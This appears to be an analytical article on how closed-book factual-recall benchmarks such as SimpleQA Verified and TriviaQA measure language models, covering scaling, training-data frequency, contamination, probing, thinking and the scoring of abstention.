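With four tokens, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time scores 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. At 90% it scores about 66%. The tokens improved by 10 points and the score by 25. Lower down the scale the effect is reversed, and going from 50% to 60% per token lifts the score only from 6% to 13%. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time with little to show for it, and then seem to acquire an ability all at once. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about many reported leaps in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

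If every answer in SimpleQA Verified had four equally difficult tokens, V4-Flash's score would correspond to a per-token accuracy of 74% and V4-Pro's to 86%, a difference of 12 percentage points.

But the tokens of a name are far from independent. A model that has already written "Michio Sug" will almost certainly complete "Sugeno". If only the first token is in doubt, the exact-match score equals *p*, and nothing is exaggerated. Dates fit the formula better, since a model may get the year of an event right but not the day. The exaggeration for V4-Pro is therefore probably well below 13 points, though we'd need the models' token probabilities to measure it.

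### How much room facts take up

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports a relationship between model size and factual recall that is regular enough to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li argues that better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but that each arbitrary fact needs its own space. For example, if an institution could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that by much.

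Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. GPT-5 supplied most of the easy ones. Many of the hard ones came from public databases, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Some ask for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work, so a plausible guess at the field isn't enough. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

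That figure probably overstates the support for the theory. Li filtered the questions using a ranked set of reference models, dropping any question that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This removes bad questions, but it also removes some of the evidence against a smooth relationship with size. Even with this filtering, a size estimated from the score could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

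All the DeepSeek models above are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. For models of this kind, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variance in scores and active parameters only 41%. This makes sense if the weights not used for one token store facts that are used for others.

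Li also looked for progress over time in 100 open-weight models and, after accounting for size, found a small upward trend that was indistinguishable from zero. V4-Flash's results against V3.2 don't fit this pattern, but an average over 100 models can have exceptions.

From V4-Flash to V4-Pro, the score on SimpleQA Verified rose at a rate of 33 points per tenfold increase in size, twice Li's figure. The mix of questions could explain the difference. For questions of equal obscurity, accuracy follows an S-curve as models grow, staying near zero, then climbing, then leveling off. Accuracy on Li's seven levels of obscurity climbs at different model sizes, so the average across them is close to a straight line. SimpleQA Verified covers a narrower range of obscurity, and V4-Flash and V4-Pro seem to be on the steep part of its curve. On TriviaQA, both are near the top of the curve.

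### How often the training text mentions a fact

A question is obscure for a model at least partly because the answer rarely appears in the model's training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this for thousands of questions, they ran 2.1 terabytes of training data through a program that recognises the people, places and things named in a text, which took about three weeks.

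The counts are rough because a page can mention, for example, the Chrysler Building and its architect without saying that it was the tallest brick building in the world. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents for TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained only part of what was needed.

Scores still clearly rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, had an exact-match score of about 25% on TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and above 55% on those with around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents. Most TriviaQA questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the set mainly covers things that many people have written about, which is probably another reason it became saturated.

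In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) used a simpler measure of a subject's popularity, the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata entries, and found that models did much better on popular subjects. Page views are easy to collect even when a company keeps its training data secret, but they measure the subject's fame, not how often people state the particular fact. That difference matters for rare facts, because Kandpal and colleagues found that counting mentions of the subject or the answer alone no longer predicted accuracy when fewer than five documents mentioned both.

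Later work has found the same relationship in other settings. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through training and found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall across languages. The link appeared early and grew stronger as training continued.

### Does frequency cause the difference?

In Natural Questions, the questions about rare facts were, if anything, easier to answer for anyone who had the text. Kandpal and colleagues scored one human annotator's answers against those of four others, when all five could read the Wikipedia page. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models when the prompt contained the right paragraph.

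Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference was small.

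This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the experiment lacked a control. Deleting the documents removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, so it was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed. But a generally worse model would lose points on those questions too, and would lose the most where the first model had done well. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30% deleted would have shown how much of the drop came from having less text.

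Varied wording matters as well as the number of documents. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with invented facts, in which a model could answer questions about a fact only if its training text had stated the fact in several different ways, and repeating one sentence didn't work. A thousand copies of the same press release may therefore help a model much less than a thousand independent articles, even though the number of documents is the same.

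### Can size make up for rarity?

The accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that a model would have to be immense to match human accuracy. Their introduction gives one quadrillion parameters as an example, and a later section gives more than one quintillion, a thousand times as many. Neither number deserves much weight, because the largest model on the line had only 176 billion parameters. Models of that time also learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with V4-Pro's 33 trillion, and a rare fact usually appears more often in a larger body of text.

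Mallen and colleagues were more pessimistic that larger models would do better. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and a much larger version of GPT-3 got 19%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, because a question about someone's occupation or a country's religion has only a few likely answers. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because people chose to ask Kandpal's questions, while PopQA's least popular subjects come straight from a database. On subjects that obscure, the models may still have been in the range where added size helps little.

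Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name the field and a real piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very specific, and checked the references automatically. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

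$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. σ is the logistic function, which rises in an S-curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variance overall and 74–94% within single model families, so results depend a good deal on how a developer trains its models.

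The curve uses the logarithms of model size and of the number of works on a topic, so a larger model can make up for a less common topic. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size added about 22 points for the Llama models, and a tenfold increase in works on a topic added about 8 points across all families. By this rough comparison, it would take about 600 times as many publications on a topic to match the gain from a model ten times larger. However, publications are only a stand-in for training text, and a new paper usually adds new facts instead of repeating old ones.

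Smith and colleagues gave partial credit, so a reference with the right title and authors but a missing year still earned points. The strong effect of size in their data therefore can't come only from all-or-nothing scoring. Recalling a reference is a different task from answering a trivia question, but this result makes it more plausible that most of V4-Pro's lead on SimpleQA Verified is real.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

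T5 and other early closed-book models were trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked how many test questions were new. In a sample from Natural Questions, about a third had a near-duplicate among the training questions. For example, the test set has a question about where the cones in the eye are located, and the training set has one about where cone cells are located in the eye. Almost two thirds of the test answers also appeared as answers in the training set.

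The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions for different kinds of test question. T5 and the smaller BART are closed-book models, while DPR and FiD search Wikipedia. The last system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
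| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better than copying. Repeated questions contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points, which changes how we should read the early results on how much knowledge fits into a model's parameters. T5 correctly answered fewer than one in ten of the questions that were new in every respect.

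Memorised questions must have helped T5 a great deal, because its score fell by a factor of eight on the new questions, while FiD's fell by a factor of two. But memorised questions can't explain the whole gap, since DPR and FiD also did much worse on the new ones even though they could look up the answers. The repeated questions may also be about facts that are common in the training text, because people probably ask the same thing repeatedly when the subject is popular.

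To get a test with less overlap, Wang, Liu and Zhang trained BART on the passages from SQuAD and then asked it the questions without the passages (*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, 2021). BART had trouble reproducing the passages precisely. It also failed on many questions whose answers it seemed to have retained.

Models given only a few demonstrations, such as GPT-3 and the DeepSeek base models, don't learn from the benchmark's training questions in this way, but their training text may contain the benchmark itself.

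### Benchmarks in the training text

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it checked for overlap between test items and the training text by looking for runs of words, usually 8 to 13 long, that appeared in both. It had meant to delete these overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI therefore rescored GPT-3 on only the test items with no overlap, and the score hardly changed on most benchmarks.

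This check can miss reworded test questions and flag harmless text. For example, it flagged more than 90% of the items in SQuAD's second version, but when OpenAI inspected some of them, it found only the Wikipedia passages in the training text, not the questions and answers. Having seen a passage before may give a model an unfair advantage on a reading test, but in a closed-book test the model is supposed to have learned its facts from such passages.

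Questions from benchmarks published since then may also end up in training data, because anyone can download them with their answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on SimpleQA Verified, suspects that the training data for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct included questions from this benchmark. Epoch AI publishes its test logs, including the questions and the models' answers, but blocks bots from reading them.

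We use the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified as a sample to estimate how a model would do on other facts of similar obscurity. That estimate can be too high if the model learned the answers from a benchmark. Suppose one model learned from a web page that Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and another learned it from a copy of SimpleQA. Both can produce the fact, and exact match rightly gives both a point. But the first model has probably learned other winners of the award from the same page, while the second may have learned only the one in the test.

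One way to tell the two apart is to ask for the winners in 2009 and 2011. A contaminated model should do much worse on these questions than on the published ones, while an uncontaminated model should do about equally well if the new questions are as obscure as the old. Rewording the original question is a weaker check, since a model that memorised the item may still produce the memorised answer.

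A model that gives many of the answer key's wrong answers, when other models don't, has most likely been trained on the key. One such wrong answer is in SimpleQA Verified, which listed a longitude as Lilongwe's latitude.

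## Does a wrong answer mean the model lacks the fact?

A model may fail a question because the fact isn't in its weights. It may also have stored the fact but not recall it for this particular question, or it may say "I don't know" when its best guess would have been right. Exact match gives a zero in all three cases. (Because the key can also omit correct answers, a failed match doesn't prove that the model hallucinated, meaning that it stated a plausible falsehood, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.)

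The way to fix a wrong answer depends on its cause. A model that lacks the fact needs more training text or more parameters, but if the fact is already stored, a different prompt or generating reasoning steps before the answer may be enough.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers give the model the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, because this resembles the model's training text. The model then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. The fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either task in most of eight attempts.

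The recall test consists of four questions, given without the excerpt. Two are direct, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" The other two are reversed, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The model has to get all four right in most attempts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could write out intermediate text before answering, they still failed on 11–12%.

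The definitions create part of this gap, because a model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as recalling it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose it had a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently of the others. It would count as storing 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 99% of the facts and recalling 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 66%, even though all six were equally hard. Real results aren't independent, since a model that gets one question about a fact right will usually get the others right too, so the true effect is smaller.

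The same arithmetic can exaggerate the difference in how many well-known and obscure facts a model has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages, and it recalled 84.6% of those. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth, and it recalled 63.3% of those.

The effect of thinking is better evidence that the two tests measure different things. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. If the storage test were meaningless, thinking should have recovered about the same share of both.

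Missing facts are still a large problem for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% to 23% as model size rose from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Even for the largest models, 95–98% is probably too high for the more obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified, since training text tends to repeat Wikipedia's content many times.

This also makes it harder to interpret experiments that give a model documents. A document helps whether the fact was missing or only hard to recall, so the large gains on ListQA don't show which was the case.

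### Facts that researchers can detect inside a model

Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's internal computations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and who wrote particular books. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model's own probabilities and had a grader model mark them. If the gold answer wasn't among them, they added it.

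They then measured knowledge by ranking. They formed every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and checked which of the two got the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An outside score uses the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked if the answer is correct. The inside score comes from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers the model computes while processing the question and answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the test answers itself.

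The table shows Gemma 2's scores on the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
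| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses", the gold answer, in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first.

On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models differ a lot in how much of their knowledge they express. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe put the gold answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

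Some of those 9% must be luck, because a random ranking of one correct answer and four wrong ones puts the correct one first a fifth of the time. To find out how much is luck, researchers could add a wrong answer that the model never generated and count how often the probe ranks it first.

Ranking a correct answer first is also easier than producing it. A student may recognize the right name in a list but fail to recall it in an exam, and exact match tests only recall. Still, the result shows that the weights can hold usable information about an answer that the model almost never gives. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 answers also raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the models always took the most probable token. If the gold answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

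Other researchers have found similar gaps with other methods. Orgad et al. (2025), in *LLMs Know More than They Show*, report that a model may encode the right answer internally and still consistently generate a wrong one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its more probable candidates.

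### Asking for the same fact in another way

Ordinary rewording of a question seems to make little difference to a model's answers on average, though wording should matter if the model has stored a fact but can't always recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares questions that stay close to the source article's wording with more natural versions. In 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking, no difference was significant after correction for the number of tests.

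Averages can hide changes in individual answers, because a model may gain as many correct answers as it loses when the prompt changes. In the test by Hua and colleagues, the prompt affected the verdict on 6 of 50 questions. A less natural format can do more harm. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, models that had learned invented capitals from ordinary sentences couldn't give them in a list.

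Reversing the question has a clearer effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In a multiple-choice test, however, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones for four models and easier for the other nine. The models can therefore often recognise the answer to a reverse question that they can't produce, though they may sometimes choose it by ruling out the other options.

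A model may also answer a question correctly when it is asked alone but get it wrong when it is part of a longer question. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* covers 600 topics with five questions each. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the five questions both separately and combined into one long question per topic. A grader model marked both versions. For nearly every model, the two verdicts agreed on 73–78% of the facts. Most of this agreement came from facts the model got wrong both times, which counted as agreement even if the two wrong answers were different.

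The verdicts therefore differed on about a quarter of the facts, partly because of grading errors. The grader agreed with a human 92.0% of the time on short answers and 94.8% on long ones. If its errors were independent, exactly one of the two verdicts would be wrong about 12% of the time. Correcting for this lowers the estimated disagreement from 22–27% to about 13–19%.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Handling several requests at once may make recall harder. The model that wrote the questions may also have left the obscure facts for last, in which case the drop overstates that effect. Accuracy was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. The researchers describe this as momentum, but it could simply mean that some topics are easier than others.

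### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking has an obvious use in mathematics, where each step depends on the one before. It is less obvious why it should help a model remember who won an award, but it does. DeepSeek tested its post-trained V4 models on SimpleQA Verified at three levels of effort:

| Thinking effort | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 45.0 |
| High | 28.9 | 46.2 |
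| Maximum | 34.1 | 57.9 |

On a test with 1,000 questions, V4-Pro's 1.2-point gain from high effort could be chance, but its 12.9-point gain from maximum effort could not. The larger gain may not come from extra time alone, because DeepSeek trained the levels differently and, at the maximum level, adds an instruction to be extremely thorough and check every assumption. If the model also declined fewer questions at this level, that would account for some of the improvement.

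V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2 on the same questions, but it was tested differently, so comparing it with these scores doesn't establish that post-training lowered the score by 10 points or that thinking restored those points. The base model saw 25 demonstrations, which show the expected form of an answer and also suggest that every question gets one. DeepSeek scored the base model by exact match, but for the post-trained model it reports the share of single attempts that were correct, which is not an exact-match score. The post-trained model's answers were also drawn at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes gave an answer other than its most likely one.

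Since exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, the base model probably gave more correct answers than the post-trained model without thinking. The scores don't show how much of the difference comes from lost facts and how much from the demonstrations, the random sampling or a greater tendency to decline to answer. To find out, DeepSeek would have to give both models the same demonstrations and have the same grader mark their answers.

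Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps. They tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. Thinking helped no more on complex questions than on simple ones, and 903 of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only a single fact. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into simpler ones.

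The researchers then replaced Gemini's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text must matter. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the filler apparently helps by letting it do more computation before it answers. For example, Gemini gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame without thinking, but the right one (2018) after enough filler. The benefit on SimpleQA Verified peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

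The content of the thoughts also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thoughts, deleted any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, such lists of facts helped considerably more than equally long filler.

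*Thinking to Recall* attributes most of the benefit of thinking to these related facts. It bases that conclusion mainly on the probability that at least one of many attempts is correct. On a single attempt, which is what an ordinary score measures, filler did almost as well as real thinking, which scored 27.9% and 56.9%.

Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because some of those facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact from its own thoughts separately, using web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thoughts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted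 the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and took a slope below 1 as evidence of harm. This evidence is weak, because random error in the rates without false facts also flattens the slope.

In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), Sun, Wang and colleagues improved models' closed-book scores by having them recite a relevant passage from memory before answering. Today's thinking models may still not make full use of this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already thinks by default, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same words didn't help on mathematics problems, perhaps because training had already taught the model to reason well about those.

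### Why guessing pays

A model may decline to answer even when it has a good candidate. Exact match gives an abstention zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

This changes if wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can expect

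$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

points from giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%.

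In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring rules encourage models to make things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose the models that do best on such tests will tend to choose models that guess. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

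They also argue that some guessing starts before post-training. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, and a date that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. This is the same rule as above, solved for the penalty. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

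The argument shows what scoring rules reward, but not how much those rules have influenced models. Some recent models decline most hard questions, so developers can train models to abstain despite the benchmarks.

### How often models decline

When Epoch AI put the SimpleQA Verified questions to models without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore couldn't have scored more than 18%, however many of the facts it had stored. Comparing its accuracy with Gemini's would mostly have measured how willing each model was to guess.

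On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models with every question that this is "a guessing game, not a test", that errors carry no penalty, and that they should give their single best guess. It chose the wording after trying nine versions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to less than 1%. Epoch AI also withdrew the scores it had measured without the instruction.

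The new scores are a better measure of what models can recall, since they no longer depend much on how cautious the models are. But they don't measure whether a model would warn a user that it isn't sure. They also include more lucky guesses, though luck probably adds little when the answer is an obscure name.

### One example under several scoring rules

Suppose models A and B take a test with 1,000 questions. A answers all of them and gets 500 right. B declines 400 and gets 450 of the other 600 right. The table shows both models' scores under several rules.

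| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 75% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 50 | 56.25 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | 0 | 30 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3 points off per error | −100 | 0 |

A leads only on overall accuracy, and even that lead may not reflect greater knowledge. If B guessed on the 400 questions it declined and got 50 right, its results would be identical to A's. B may have recalled as many facts as A and then withheld its lower-confidence answers.

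The 50 extra correct answers would come with 350 errors, or seven errors for each correct answer. A therefore scores higher if the penalty for an error is less than 1/7 of a point, and B scores higher if it is more. This agrees with the threshold formula, since a penalty of 1/7 makes guessing worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 12.5%, and 50 out of 400 is 12.5%.

SimpleQA's F1 doesn't charge a fixed penalty, but it does discourage wild guesses. If a model answers *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the harmonic mean of *C*/*N* and *C*/*A* simplifies to

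$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N+A}$$

Each further guess adds 1 to *A* and, with probability *p*, also adds 1 to *C*. The expected score rises only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*N* + *A*), half the current F1. B should therefore guess if it is more than about 28% sure. A model with an F1 of 20 should guess if it is more than 10% sure, so weaker models can raise their expected score with less certain guesses than stronger models can.

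AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is stricter. Its main score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so A would score 0 and B would score 30. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. This would be 500 out of 500 (100%) for A and 150 out of 550 (27%) for B.

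The rates for current models vary just as widely. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The order of the developers has changed since Epoch AI's earlier measurements, in which a Gemini model almost never declined and the Claude models often did. The two tests use different questions, prompts and effort settings, so differences between the models may not account for all of the change.

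A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Scoring penalties can reward caution only if models respond to them sensibly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried stating the threshold in the prompt in a 2026 version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all of them scored worse than if they had declined every question.

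Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With this line in place, the stated threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the rate fell by less than a percentage point.

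The small models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate how likely their answers were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether they would give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Estimating their own confidence therefore wasn't the only problem, at least for these small models.

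## When can two scores be compared?

Two exact-match scores are comparable only if both models answered the same questions under the same conditions, which may not be the case even when the scores come from the same benchmark. For example, T5-11B with extra training on names and dates scored 51.0 on TriviaQA's development questions and 60.5 on the official Wikipedia test questions. This 9.5-point difference is more than three times the gap between DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro on TriviaQA.

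### Versions of TriviaQA

TriviaQA's unfiltered version includes every question, while the filtered version includes only those for which Joshi and colleagues found supporting documents. The Wikipedia version is the part of the filtered version whose documents come from Wikipedia, and the other documents come from the wider web. The official test answers are private, so testers had to submit their models' answers to an online server.

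OpenAI used this server to get GPT-3's few-shot score of 71.2. By 2023 the server was no longer available, so Meta used the "filtered" development questions instead, as it explains in *LLaMA*. LLaMA-65B's best score of 73.0 and GPT-3's 71.2 therefore come from different questions, and we can't tell from these scores which model would do better on the same questions.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) shows how much the choice of questions can affect scores. It reports results on two versions of a question set for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and for the older Gopher. DeepMind did not fine-tune either model on the questions, so only the questions differ between the versions.

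| Demonstrations | Chinchilla, "unfiltered, test" | Chinchilla, "filtered, dev" | Gopher, "unfiltered, test" | Gopher, "filtered, dev" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0 | 55.4 | 52.8 | 43.5 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| 64 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 57.2 |

Both models always scored higher on the "unfiltered" test questions, but the gap ranged from 4.1 to 11.6 points, so no fixed correction can convert one score into the other. With 64 demonstrations, LLaMA-65B scored 73.0, which is 8.4 points above Chinchilla's comparable score of 64.6. Using Chinchilla's unfiltered score of 72.3 instead would make the two models look about level.

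The labels "filtered" and "unfiltered" are in quotation marks because researchers use them inconsistently. DeepMind describes the filtered set as the one used in open-book work and compares Chinchilla's score on it with the score of a retrieval system by Izacard and Grave. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) uses the same split as Izacard and Grave and reports 11,313 test questions. But *Awakening Augmented Generation* (2024) calls the open-domain version "unfiltered". DeepMind's "filtered" questions may therefore be the same 11,313 that other researchers call "unfiltered".

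Sources also disagree about which questions GPT-3 was tested on. Meta writes that OpenAI used the unfiltered test set, while *Generate rather than Retrieve* reports that GPT-3 was tested on the 7,993 development questions of the Wikipedia version.

The number of questions identifies a question set better than its label does, because the same set can have different labels. The same 11,313 questions are a test set in *Generate rather than Retrieve* and a development set in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024). *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) describes another closed-book version, with 138,384 training and 17,944 test questions. These total 156,328, but Joshi and colleagues released only 110,495 question-answer pairs, so some questions must appear more than once. This version probably lists some questions once for their Wikipedia documents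 and again for their web documents. If so, those questions would count twice in the score.

### Two sets of T5 scores

Scores can also change between versions of the same paper. When OpenAI compared GPT-3 with T5 in 2020, it reported that T5-11B with additional pretraining scored 36.6 on Natural Questions and 44.7 on WebQuestions. The final version of the T5 paper reports 34.8 and 40.8 for the same model.

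OpenAI's figures match an earlier version of the paper, for which Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 for 10,000 steps on all the available training questions and tested the result. According to *Closed Book Question Answering w/ T5*, the documentation of their code, the other scores come from models trained for 20,000 steps on about 90% of the training questions. They kept the saved copy from each of these runs that did best on the remaining 10%. The table includes T5.1.1-XXL, the variant trained only on unlabelled text before the extra practice.

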